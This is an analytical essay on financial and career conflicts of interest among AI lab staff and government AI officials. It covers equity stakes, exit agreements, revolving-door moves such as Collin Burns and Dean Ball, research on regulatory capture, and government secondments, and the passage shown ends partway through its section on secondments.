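| Combined stake of Anthropic employees | $232 billion | Press estimate |
| Anthropic employees with over $10 million | Up to 2,800 | Hill.com's estimate |
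| OpenAI stock pay per employee, 2025 | About $1.5 million | Press analysis of investor data |
| OpenAI share sale, October 2025 | $6.6 billion | Press reports from unnamed sources |

The founders of Anthropic are in a different position from their staff. Fore values each of the seven founders' stakes at about $19.9 billion. They also sold some shares in the listing for a combined total of nearly $2 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Listing Turns 5,300 Employees Into Paper Millionaires* (2026).

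### What a 2% change is worth

Suppose a government adviser still holds the average Anthropic stake of $44 million, and a proposed rule would move the share price by 2%. The adviser would gain or lose about $880,000 before tax, which is four and a half years' salary at the top of the ordinary US federal pay scale ($195,200 in 2025). An adviser with a $10 million stake would gain or lose $200,000, or about one year's salary.

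The 2% figure is made up, and most rules would probably move the price by less. It is also small compared with the share's ordinary swings. Anthropic closed at $97.17 on its first day of trading and $88.30 on its second, a 9% fall that no new rule caused. An adviser whose shares have gained and lost millions of dollars in an afternoon may not think much about a 2% change.

It is also unclear how much a rich person cares about losing $880,000. Someone who would still have $43 million can afford to lose both that money and the job by giving honest advice. A recent hire with $1 million in equity would lose only $20,000 under the same rule, but may need the money for a house. I know of no measurement of which of them would give more slanted advice. Conflict rules based only on the dollar value of a holding assume that the richer person would.

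Anthropic has increasingly tried to hire people who care about the work more than the money, according to Fore. But candidates who want the job have a strong incentive to say they do.

### Which way the interest points

Lab shareholders can gain or lose from a strict rule, because it can affect a company's value in several ways at once. Suppose a law requires outside testing before release, and the fees and delays cost a lab 1% of its value. If some smaller rivals can't afford the tests and drop out, the lab might pick up business worth 3% of its value, and its shareholders would gain 2% overall. Customers such as banks and hospitals might also buy more from a lab whose models an outsider had tested. If no rival drops out and customers don't care about the tests, the shareholders lose the 1%.

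Warnings of danger are just as hard to interpret. They may impress investors, but they can also badly hurt the company, as happened to Anthropic with the Fable 5 shutdown in June 2026.

How a limit on AI development would affect employees' shares depends partly on whether it binds one company or all of them. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's listing document, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that Anthropic would accept outside evaluators working inside the company but would slow its development only if the whole industry did. On the same reading, Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to use AI to build better AI. A rule that stopped only Anthropic from doing this would badly hurt its shareholders, but an industry-wide rule might protect its position, so an employee who calls for industry-wide limits isn't clearly speaking against their own interest.

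Industry-wide limits could still lower the value of the shares, because the price already reflects expectations of enormous growth. Gerry Tsoukalas, an Oxford professor quoted by Cameron, said that Anthropic's valuation "assumes it wins at absolutely everything". If he is right, anything that slowed the whole industry would probably lower the price, even if Anthropic kept its lead. A lower price seems to me the more likely effect of a strict limit, though not of a modest testing rule.

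Now that Anthropic has a public share price, outsiders can try to measure whether a rule raises or lowers it. The usual method is an event study, which takes the share's movement on the day a rule becomes public and subtracts the movement expected from the wider market. For a single rule, the result would be very noisy. If the share's daily movements for unrelated reasons follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 4% (an assumed figure), it will move up or down by at least 2% on about 62% of ordinary days. A 2% jump after an announcement would therefore give an official almost no evidence of the rule's effect.

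People who play down the dangers of AI can also own shares in AI companies. Yann LeCun, a prominent critic of claims that AI threatens humanity, was Meta's chief AI scientist before founding a company to develop an alternative to today's language models. A founder in that position gains if investors decide that the current approach is a dead end, and may lose if lawmakers write strict rules for all advanced AI. LeCun doubted both the danger and the current approach long before he founded the company, so the company can't have caused those opinions.

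Anthropic treats share ownership as a possible source of bias in its own governance. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect most of the board, and Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the trustees as "financially disinterested". But the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, according to Mowshowitz, and they have the most money at stake.

Someone who owns no shares in an AI company can still have an interest in its success. Dina (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price* that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has no equity in the company and said that if putting its mission first makes the share price drop, "then it falls". His position and reputation still depend on how OpenAI does.

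### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced his resignation in a post that drew more than 100 million views. Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that neither company was acting responsibly.

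Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months, two months short of when his first equity would have vested. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Axios. How much he gave up is not public. Anyone who resigns loses their unvested equity, but Coxon could have collected his first installment by keeping quiet for two more months. On a standard four-year schedule, that would have been an eighth of the grant.

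He would have reached that point in November, the month in which Anthropic listed.

Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares, which makes it hard to dismiss his warning as a sales pitch for the company. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, argues that this shields him from the charge of hoping to make millions from the listing. But he still owned OpenAI equity, which could be worth a lot after his more than two years at the company. He stood to gain if alarming talk raises the value of AI companies, and to lose if it leads to strict rules. OpenAI might also benefit if his post drove customers or staff away from Anthropic. Helping OpenAI this way is not a convincing motive, since Coxon accused both companies, and a plan to profit from the post would have been strange. An official should still know about the remaining holding before asking him for advice.

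The lost shares are evidence that Coxon meant what he said, but they have no bearing on whether AI will kill anyone. An official would need his reasons to judge that, and several journalists complained that he gave few. Forlini wanted documents or specific examples of negligence, and quoted Ian Krietzberg of Puck News, who said that Coxon had revealed no private information about either company. Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He expected the pressure to race to make it cut corners later, a forecast that outsiders can discuss without his help.

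The post's claim about what his colleagues believe was easier to check than the rest. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and did not resign, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. So a senior employee who stayed through the run-up to the listing held much the same view as one who gave up his shares. That counts against the idea that equity keeps lab staff from admitting to such fears, at least at Anthropic, where voicing them is part of the company's public image. Hubinger's agreement is weaker evidence about the danger itself, because the two men worked at the same lab and had probably heard the same arguments.

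### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until 2024, OpenAI used equity to keep former employees quiet. In May of that year, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that the company asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise it or mention that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the agreement, could lose all of their vested equity.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on OpenAI's governance team, refused to sign the exit agreement when he left in April 2024. He said the equity he stood to lose was about 85% of his family's net worth, and the New York Times put its value at about $1.7 million. This equity was pay for work he had already done, unlike the unearned shares that Coxon later gave up.

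Altman responded that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he had not known about the provision and that he was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents with his signature that contained such terms. Some of the documents also let OpenAI exclude former employees from its tender offers. For a holder of private shares, this threat is nearly as serious as confiscation, because shares that nobody may buy cannot be turned into cash.

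Within days, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested units and released them from their promise not to criticise the company, unless the promise was mutual. CNBC reported that in June 2024 OpenAI also agreed to let former staff sell in future tender offers on the same terms as current staff. Anthropic had also used non-disparagement terms in some exit agreements. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, acknowledged this in July 2024 and said that the company was removing the terms and would not enforce old ones against people who raised safety concerns.

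While OpenAI's agreements were in force, an official could learn very little from its former employees' silence. A former employee who voiced no complaint might have been satisfied with the company's safety work, or might have stayed quiet to protect most of their savings. Asking would not have helped, because an honest answer would have broken the agreement. A stock market listing should weaken this pressure, because once the lock-up ends, former employees can sell their shares through a broker without needing the company to arrange a buyer.

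### Shares held through a spouse

An adviser can also have a large interest in a company through a spouse, even if the adviser owns no shares and has never worked there. Couples generally share their wealth, which is why US ethics law counts a spouse's holdings as the official's own. The adviser will also want to protect the spouse's job and reputation.

Holden Karnofsky is the best-known example in AI policy. He co-founded Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, and in 2024 became a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington. There he wrote about "if-then commitments", in which a company promises that if its model gains a specified dangerous ability, it will have specified protections in place or delay the model. The work included a disclosure that he was married to the president of Anthropic and had financial exposure to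 both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. His wife, Daniela Amodei, co-founded Anthropic after working at OpenAI.

The interest was relevant to the subject of the work because Anthropic had adopted an if-then policy in 2023. If governments had required the same of every company, Anthropic would have had less to change than competitors without such a policy, but it would also have lost the freedom to drop its own. A reader who knew about the marriage could look for arguments that favored Anthropic's version. But the disclosure didn't include amounts, and readers couldn't have learned from it whether the interest was a reason to support or oppose such a requirement.

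In January 2025 Karnofsky joined Anthropic's technical staff, where his work included its safety policy, so he then had a job at the company as well as his household's stake in it. The move doesn't show that he wrote the Carnegie papers with a job in mind. His concern about AI also came before the shares, since Open Philanthropy made the risks of advanced AI a priority in 2016, five years before Anthropic existed. But the shares could still have influenced his later, more specific views about which rules would work.

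The household's interest has grown greatly since the disclosure. At the listing price, Amodei's stake was worth about $19.9 billion, so the 2% change in the earlier illustration would raise or lower its value by about $400 million. Amodei and the other founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. Even if the couple counted only the remaining fifth as their own, the same change would be worth about $80 million to them.

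## Moves between AI companies and government

Conflicts of interest can also arise when staff move between regulated companies and government, in either direction, which is known as the revolving door. Someone who leaves a lab for a government post may still own its shares, have friends there and think the way its staff think. An official who hopes to join a lab may want to please it while still in office. A remedy for one problem may not fix the other, because an official who has sold all their shares can still hope for a job at a lab.

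### From a lab into government

Governments usually hire from AI labs to get people who have worked on frontier models, but those people may also own shares in the lab.

Loyalty to a former employer is harder to deal with than shares, which an official can sell. A tester who spent four years at a lab knows the people whose work they now have to criticise, and may trust the lab's internal tests because they once ran them. Former employees can also be biased against a company. Someone who resigned in anger, or who is anxious to look independent, may read every ambiguous result as proof of carelessness. An outsider who learns that an official once worked at OpenAI therefore can't tell whether the official favours the company or is biased against it, or how they will treat its competitors.

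Government recruits from outside AI companies have ties too. David Sacks came to the White House from venture capital with investments in AI companies, and a recruit from a safety charity may have built a career on funding from a donor who fears AI.

### Collin Burns and Chris Fall

In April 2026 the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, who had been a researcher at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, to run CAISI. He was out of the job within days, after reportedly selling his Anthropic equity to take it. Anthropic's shares began trading on the stock market seven months later.

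The Washington Post reported on April 24 that the White House had fired Burns. Khanna (2026), a letter from the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna to the commerce secretary, cites the Post's report and says Burns was removed four days into his tenure. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) gives the Commerce Department's milder account, that Burns was still completing the hiring formalities when the department chose someone else. An official thanked him for his willingness to serve. According to a note under the article, it originally described Burns as leaving CAISI, so its account changed on one of the disputed points, whether he had ever started.

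The accounts also differ on who made the decision. Unnamed administration officials told reporters that nobody had informed them of the appointment, according to the Fortune article *Trump’s AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did* (Goldman, 2026). That would make sense if Commerce had chosen Burns on its own and the White House had then overruled it. The department said only that it had decided to go in a different direction.

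Press accounts agree more about why he left. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes the removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic, and The Next Web's *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months* attributes it to his ties to the company. Anthropic had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models, and the defense secretary had declared the company a supply chain risk.

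There were reasonable grounds to worry about Burns's impartiality. Selling his shares would have ended his financial stake in Anthropic, but he still had former colleagues there and might have wanted to go back. CAISI tests Anthropic's models, and in April 2026 the most urgent one was Mythos. If Burns had recused himself from every decision about Anthropic, CAISI's director would have had no say on that model. But the reports describe hostility to the company, and none mentions an assessment of whether Burns could be impartial. His time at OpenAI, whose models CAISI also tests, doesn't seem to have raised concerns. Four days was hardly long enough to show whether he favored his former employer.

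The episode may make it harder for government to recruit researchers from AI labs, who now know that someone gave up shares for a government job and lost the job in the same week because of problems that selling the shares could not solve.

His successor, Chris Fall, had no such ties. He had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term and then spent nearly four years at MITRE, a nonprofit research organisation. He took over in late April and resigned on July 20. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment was always meant to be temporary. The April announcement, as Mitchell quotes it, calls Fall the "next Director" and mentions no time limit. In his letter, Khanna describes both men as ousted by the White House and asks the department to justify each removal. No published source establishes whether Fall left by choice. Hiring a director from outside the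 labs didn't give CAISI stable leadership, so Burns's old job can't explain all of the turnover.

### Lab alumni who test models

Other people from the labs have stayed in government testing for years. Paul Christiano became head of AI safety at CAISI in 2024 and still held the post in mid-2026, according to Transformer. His job is to design and run tests of frontier models for dangerous abilities. He once ran the language model alignment team at OpenAI, according to the Commerce Department's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*. He also founded a research charity whose testing project became METR, an outside evaluator of AI models. The announcement doesn't mention that he had been a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a position he gave up to join the government.

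In March 2024 the technology site VentureBeat reported that some staff at CAISI's parent agency were threatening to resign over Christiano's expected appointment. They objected to his links with effective altruism, a movement that has put a lot of money into research on AI risk, and feared for the institute's objectivity. His own financial interests had little to do with the controversy. Neither Christiano's opponents nor Burns's, who thought Burns was too close to a company, pointed to a biased test.

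Britain's AI Security Institute also has former AI company staff in senior posts. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, worked on governance at OpenAI and is now also the prime minister's AI adviser. Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before becoming the institute's chief scientist. But the interim director it appointed in September 2025 came from GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency.

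There is a little evidence on how this institute treats its leaders' former employers. According to Transformer, OpenAI's published safety document for GPT-5.6 lists several vulnerabilities that the institute found, as does Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable. The institute's technology chief is a former OpenAI employee, so the OpenAI findings count against the crudest worry about loyalty, that alumni approve their old company's products without scrutiny. They don't show whether alumni favor their old company in subtler ways, because the companies write the documents and outsiders don't know which weaknesses the testers missed or judged too minor to report.

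Transformer also notes that the same documents list no vulnerabilities found by CAISI. The difference probably has more to do with money than with loyalty, since both bodies employ lab alumni and the British one has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. (Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, also pays for work on AI safety and so has views of its own on how strong such bodies should be.)

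A testing body could measure whether evaluators' past employment at an AI lab affects their findings. It could give one of the lab's models to two equally skilled teams, one with former employees of the lab and one without, and compare how many faults each team finds and how severe it rates them. A single comparison would prove little, but a consistent gap would show up over dozens of models.

### From government to the labs

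Elizabeth Kelly ran CAISI for its first year, under its original name. She oversaw the agreements that let CAISI test OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release, according to Insurance Journal (2025). She left in February 2025, soon after Trump took office, and later joined Anthropic as its head of "beneficial deployments". An official dealing with a company and then working for it is a standard conflict-of-interest concern, though it is hard to see what special favor Anthropic could have received, since the agreements were voluntary and OpenAI had one too.

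The most ambitious attempt to count such moves is *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026), by the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group that campaigns against corporate influence on government appointments. It lists more than 100 former senior Biden administration officials who went on to the AI industry. The researchers searched for former officials who now work for AI companies or sit on their boards, judged seniority from job titles and the scope of the work, and checked careers against professional biographies and government records.

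The headline figure covers much more than frontier labs, because the Revolving Door Project's definition of the AI industry includes chip makers, defense contractors, lobby groups, investment firms that prominently back AI startups, and consultancies with AI clients. The project's *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026) reports that OpenAI had hired 22 of the officials, Anthropic 14 and Meta 9. OpenAI and Anthropic together account for roughly a third of the total.

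The count also lacks a baseline. A hundred people would be 2.5% of the about 4,000 political posts a US president has to fill, and a smaller share of the project's pool, which also includes senior career staff. Whether that is a lot depends on how many of their colleagues went to banks, law firms or universities. The project accepts that the Trump administration's cuts may have pushed some career officials out, but answers that the private sector has plenty of jobs outside AI.

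An official can be on the list without having made any decision about the future employer. Two of OpenAI's recruits came from the Commerce Department office that subsidised chip manufacturing, where decisions affected the supply of AI chips. One of Meta's recruits, who now manages a child safety project, came from the State Department, and it is much less clear what he could have done for Meta there. The tracker counts both kinds of move the same way.

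The project mainly fears that these people will return to government. It suspects that AI companies are hiring Democrats now to have friends in the next Democratic administration, and it wants that administration to keep them out of senior posts, especially in AI policy and procurement. Officials who went back would bring any shares and loyalties they had acquired at the company.

Companies have also hired from the Trump administrations. Eastmoney's *美国AI巨头打响华盛顿关系战* (2026), a Chinese news report, reported at least two such hires at Anthropic and at least three at OpenAI in the year to October 2026. The table lists four people who made this move.

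| Person | Government role | Company role | Date of company role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chris Liddell | White House deputy chief of staff, first Trump term | Anthropic board member | February 2026 |
| Dean Ball | AI adviser at the White House science office | Head of Strategic Futures, OpenAI | July 2026 |
| Sihao Huang | Led the AI team at the White House science office | Head of frontier compute strategy, Anthropic | September 2026 |
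| Thomas Lind | AI policy at the Office of the National Cyber Director | National security policy team, OpenAI | Confirmed around the start of October 2026 |

Liddell's appointment is a weak example of a possible reward for actions in office, because he had left the White House five years earlier. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic brings on policy heavyweight from Trump’s first term* notes that the appointment followed public friction between Anthropic and the administration. The company may therefore have valued his standing with Republicans more than anything he had done in office.

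Michelle Nie Duncan, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, explained both sides' motives in Eastmoney's report. She said the labs have learned that the administration is able and willing to hurt them through procurement, export controls and supply chain designations. Officials, she said, see a chance to take part in enormous stock market listings, and those who want to shape AI governance may have more influence inside a lab than in government. The former head of the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, a small group that studied long-term threats, gave a reason of the latter kind. In Washington Technology's *Former head of ‘Pentagon’s think tank’ joins Anthropic* (2026), he says he joined the company partly to work on what happens to institutions if AI systems start to improve themselves. The Pentagon had closed his office in 2025, so he didn't leave a secure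 post for a better offer.

Such hires can also backfire. Goldman's Fortune article suggests that Anthropic's recruitment of Biden officials may have soured its relations with Trump's team. If so, the company gained contacts in one party but provoked hostility from the other, and Burns may have been one of the people this hurt.

### Dean Ball

Ball was a main author of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which set the government's general approach to AI. He left the White House the following month and joined OpenAI about eleven months later. According to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer*, his new team works on the risks of frontier AI, its effect on jobs, and the relationship between labs, governments and society. Dina treats the hire as part of OpenAI's preparation for a stock market listing.

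Ball held views that suited the AI labs before he entered government, so he didn't have to change them in the hope of a job at OpenAI. His 2025 proposal for private governance, for example, would have let developers submit to approved private overseers in return for protection from some lawsuits. OpenAI may have hired him for the views he already held, in which case the prospect of a job didn't affect the Action Plan.

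Still, this kind of hiring can influence officials who see it. If labs make offers to people who favor light rules but not to those who favor heavy ones, a young official can conclude that favoring light rules improves their chances of a job at a lab. Ball doesn't fit this pattern perfectly. Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026) describes him as a vocal critic of both the industry and the government, and OpenAI's chief strategy officer said the company expected to disagree with him at times.

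Ball also kept his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, and promises in its post *That Untravell'd World* that nobody at OpenAI will approve his writing in advance. That guards against censorship by the company, but he still has a personal stake in how it does. He is also still a fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, according to the Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a series openly critical of its subjects. Readers who find his work under the think tank's name may not realise that he works for OpenAI.

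### Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar

Cuéllar, a former justice of California's supreme court, advised the state on AI policy before joining Anthropic. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom, who had just vetoed a bill to regulate frontier models, chose him to help lead a working group on what the state should do instead. The group's final report in June 2025 recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices, that outsiders be able to check their claims, and that the law protect whistleblowers. California passed a law along these lines in September 2025, with Anthropic's support. Cuéllar became a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust in January 2026 and the company's first Chief Global Affairs Officer that August. According to Anthropic, he leads its policy work and its relations with governments.

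The dates give little support to the idea that Cuéllar planned his move to Anthropic. He had taken over a research center at Stanford only in July, and the chair of its board called his departure a surprise, according to Social Science Space's *Cuéllar Leaving Newly Begun Post at CASBS for Global Policy Role* (2026). He probably would not have started that job if he had expected to leave for Anthropic a month later. Fei-Fei Li, another of the group's leaders, had already co-founded an AI company when the group's work began, so her interest was more immediate than his in a job that nobody had yet offered him.

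Cuéllar's case also shows that an official can please a future employer without being lenient. Anthropic publicly favors moderate regulation, so an official who wanted its approval might recommend disclosure rules, while one who hoped to work for a lab that opposes such rules might recommend none. An official who sincerely believed in disclosure would have written the same report as one seeking Anthropic's approval, so readers can't infer the motive from the report.

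His second move deserves as much attention as the first because he helped oversee Anthropic as a trustee and then took a job under the people he had overseen. The trust's rules bar trustees from holding a stake in the company, but a trustee can still hope for a job there.

### Pleasing a future employer or impressing one

The prospect of a job at an AI company could be valuable enough to influence an official's decisions. An official who joined OpenAI and received its average 2025 stock pay each year for four years would get about $6 million. If going easy on the company raised the official's chance of an offer by five percentage points, that leniency would be worth $300,000 to the official on average, or about a year and a half's pay at the top of the ordinary federal scale.

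The same arithmetic applies to strictness. A company that needs people who can find flaws in its models, or predict what a tough regulator will do, may prefer to hire the official who was strictest with it. If strictness raised the chance of an offer by five percentage points, the $300,000 would give the official an incentive to be strict.

Under what economists call the rent-seeking hypothesis, officials do favors for the companies that may hire them. Under the human capital hypothesis, they instead work harder and more aggressively, because this builds and displays the skills that employers pay for. A variant of the human capital hypothesis is that officials gain from making the rules complicated if companies hire them for their knowledge of those rules.

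US law restricts some contacts between former officials and their old agencies but generally lets them take industry jobs, so the incentive exists under either hypothesis. Determining its direction requires evidence, and researchers have found some in other fields.

### What researchers have measured

Patent examiners provide the clearest evidence of favors. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann (2018) studied examiners who left the US patent office for law firms that file applications for inventors. Examiners make many similar decisions and, within a technical field, have little control over which applications they receive. The researchers could therefore compare each examiner's decisions on applications from the future employer and from other firms. Examiners granted roughly 15% more patents to the firms that later hired them.

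Examiners also favored firms that might have hired them but never did, such as firms in places where they were likely to want to live. The favoritism was strongest in years when the firms were recruiting. Both results make it hard to argue that the examiners' future employers just had better applications. The extra patents granted also seem to have been worse, since later patents cited them less.

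Ed deHaan, Simi Kedia, Kevin Koh and Shivaram Rajgopal (2015), in *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes*, followed the careers of 336 Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. They measured toughness by how much of investors' losses the SEC recovered, whether criminal proceedings followed, and whether the SEC named the chief executive as a defendant. Overall, lawyers who later joined private law firms got tougher results than those who didn't, but some subgroups, including lawyers based in Washington, showed signs of leniency.

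The SEC results may partly reflect talent, since the best lawyers win more and get more job offers. These lawyers might have been just as tough if private firms had never hired from the SEC. The results still count against widespread favors, which would have pushed the figures the other way.

Credit analysts at private rating agencies are in a position like a regulator's, since they grade companies that may later employ them. *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) examined analysts who left to work for a company they had rated. It compared each analyst's rating with other agencies' ratings of the same company at the same time. Before the move, the analysts' ratings of their future employers rose relative to the other agencies' ratings by a fraction of one step on the rating scale. Their ratings of other companies showed no such inflation.

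In *The Job Rating Game*, Elisabeth Kempf (2020) compared the ratings that Moody's analysts gave to bundles of loans between 2000 and 2009 with how the loans later performed. Analysts who went on to join investment banks had been more accurate than their colleagues, as the human capital hypothesis predicts. But their ratings were too generous for the small share of deals arranged by the bank that later hired them.

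Together, these results suggest that people who want a better job do better work in general but are more lenient toward the particular company that may hire them. The results for SEC lawyers are consistent with this. These lawyers mostly fought companies while hoping to join law firms, so a tough case against a company also showed their skills to a future employer.

Companies that hire former government staff may be paying for expertise, access or both. Sophie Shive and Margaret Forster (2017), in *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*, found that measures of risk at US financial firms fell in the quarter after they hired a former regulator. This suggests the firms were buying knowledge of how to manage risk, although a firm that had already decided to become more careful might hire a regulator for that reason. Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen (2012), in *Revolving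 Door Lobbyists*, found that lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator brought in 24% less revenue after the senator left office. The lobbyists still knew as much about policy, so clients must have been paying partly for access.

### Which findings carry over to AI

The conflict looks worse in AI than in finance because there are fewer possible employers. A Moody's analyst could hope to join one of many banks, and only a small share of the deals they rated came from the bank that eventually hired them. CAISI has had testing agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI. A tester who wants to work on frontier models in the private sector will probably apply to one of these companies, so nearly every model they test comes from a possible employer. The exception Kempf found, for deals from an analyst's future employer, could become the usual case in AI testing.

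The nature of testing is more encouraging, because when a tester breaks a model's safeguards, the lab can rerun the attack and see that it works. Labs employ people to find such attacks, and a tester who finds nothing has shown them no skill. This puts testers in a position close to that of the SEC lawyers. But Transformer reported that in June 2026 the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments. The lab whose model was tested may still see the work, but its competitors and the public don't, so CAISI's testers have fewer ways to impress anyone else. Publication would give them more reason to be thorough.

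Policy officials have no such test, because nobody can rerun an export control decision or the wording of a White House plan to see whether the author did it well. An official who wants to impress a lab may have little to show except the result, which the lab will judge by its own interests. Companies also often hire these officials to work with government. One former Biden official at OpenAI heads its national security partnerships with the government, and another at Anthropic runs its business with civilian federal agencies. These jobs most closely resemble those in the study of lobbyists, which suggests that part of an official's value to a company is whom they know.

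The power to grant favors is also spread unevenly. Labs don't have to follow CAISI's advice, so its testers have few favors to grant. The officials who switched off Anthropic's models in June 2026, and those who later pressed for their return, could make or cost a company a great deal of money in a few days. Only a few officials were involved, and they made those decisions in private meetings. A favor would be worth the most, and be hardest to detect, under these conditions.

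The small number of decisions also means that nobody can repeat the patent study for AI. If officials normally approved 70% of models but approved 80% of those from a future employer, a researcher would need about 290 decisions in each group to have a four in five chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of statistical significance. By May 2026 CAISI had completed a little over 40 evaluations of all kinds, according to Goldman's Fortune article. A bias as large as the patent examiners' could not be detected in the record so far, so the lack of any measured bias among AI officials is not reassuring.

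Investigators can examine individual moves, as US law already requires credit rating agencies to do. When an analyst leaves for a company they helped to rate, the agency must review the analyst's work on that company's ratings in the year before the departure, and revise any ratings influenced by the prospect of the job. In a similar review for AI, investigators would ask which decisions about Anthropic or OpenAI a departing official took part in over the last year, what colleagues without a job offer had recommended, and when the official first discussed the job.

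## Secondments: doing government work on another employer's pay

In a secondment, a person works temporarily for one organisation while still employed, and often paid, by another. A secondee therefore already has a job to go back to, whereas an official who hopes to join a lab may never get an offer. Governments use secondments to borrow people they can't afford to hire, or who don't want to give up a university chair or a company career for a temporary post.

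### Who controls a secondee

The agency directs a secondee's daily work, but the home employer has more say over what happens to them afterwards. Congress created the main US scheme in the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970. According to *Intergovernment Personnel Act*, from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), an agency can borrow someone for up to two years and extend the loan by two more. The agreement should let the secondee return to their old post, or to one with comparable pay, duties and seniority. The agency shouldn't offer them a permanent job.

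Either side can end the loan at any time, and the agency must end it at once if the secondee stops working for the home employer. A university that disliked its professor's work in Washington could therefore call the professor back without the government's agreement.

The agreement should also describe how the secondee will use their new knowledge after the loan. When the secondee is a nurse or a city planner, this knowledge is a benefit. Someone who had tested AI models for the government would return to their lab with a sense of which weaknesses the government's testers look for and which they tend to miss, and the lab would value that. The law forbids secondees to disclose confidential information, but they will still remember what they learned.

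The agency may pay all, some or none of a secondment's cost. OPM advises that the side that benefits more should pay more, but an agency with little money will be drawn to people whose employers pay everything.

AI companies can't lend staff under the Act. The lender must be a state, local or tribal government, a university, a federally funded research center, or another organisation that can show it is a nonprofit. A nonprofit that depends on an AI company or its investors could still qualify. The GAO, Congress's audit office, found in 2022 that OPM lacks complete data, so nobody knows how many people work in government on these terms.

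### The ban on outside pay

The US criminal statute 18 USC 209 bars anyone outside the federal government from paying an executive branch employee for their government work. Both the payer and the recipient can go to prison. In an example from the ethics office's guide *Supplementation of Salary*, a highly paid executive enters government, and her former company may not make up the difference in salary.

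The ban has several exceptions. States, counties and cities may supplement an official's salary, and officials may stay in a former employer's pension or stock bonus plan. The ethics office's *Summary of the Restriction on Supplementation of Salary* also lists an exception for executive exchange and fellowship programs.

The broadest exception covers unpaid staff and "special government employees", who work for the government for no more than 130 days in any 365, with or without pay. A lab may therefore keep paying the full salary of an executive who advises the government part-time, although it may not supplement a full-time official's salary for government work. David Sacks held this status at the White House while remaining a partner at his venture capital firm.

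The exception exists because few people could afford to advise the government for a few months a year if they had to give up their other income. President Kennedy told Congress in 1961, shortly before it passed the ban, that government needed part-time experts for increasingly difficult technical problems. Special government employees must still recuse themselves from matters in which they have a financial interest, but the law relies more heavily on that duty the more a company pays them.

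### Rob Reich's loan from Stanford

Rob Reich, a political philosopher at Stanford, worked full-time at CAISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, from April 2024 to January 2025. In his talk *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance*, Reich (2025) explains that Stanford lent him to the government during his sabbatical. He jokes that one of his chief qualifications was that he cost the government nothing. Congress had never authorised or funded the institute, and he compares its budget to loose change left over at the Commerce Department. He says people from other countries are baffled that an outside body can pay for a full-time federal employee.

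Reich's secondment posed little risk of biasing his advice. Stanford doesn't sell frontier models, and a professor with a secure post has little to fear from displeasing a technology company. But the university takes research money from such companies and competes for government grants. If the institute had considered giving Stanford a grant, Reich would have had to stay out of the decision, because the conflict-of-interest law covers the financial interests of a secondee's home employer.

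Reich also had connections unrelated to who paid him. He was on the board of GiveWell, a charity evaluator, when it created Open Philanthropy. He describes having a love-hate relationship with effective altruism, so predictions of his advice based on that connection could easily have been wrong.

The loan also tied the institute to Stanford's calendar. Reich seriously considered staying in January 2025, but he was unsure what would happen to the institute under Trump, and he wanted the rest of his sabbatical for his own projects. An agency that relies on free staff has to plan around such dates and can choose only people whose employers will lend them.

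### The Biden White House

The most contested use of the Act involves Jason Matheny and Ben Buchanan. Matheny was the founding director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank, and held senior White House posts from March 2021 to June 2022. Government documents obtained by the Washington Examiner show that he used the Act to bring in Buchanan, who led CSET's work on cybersecurity and AI, to help shape AI policy (*Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*, 2026). Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the government reimbursed it every month.

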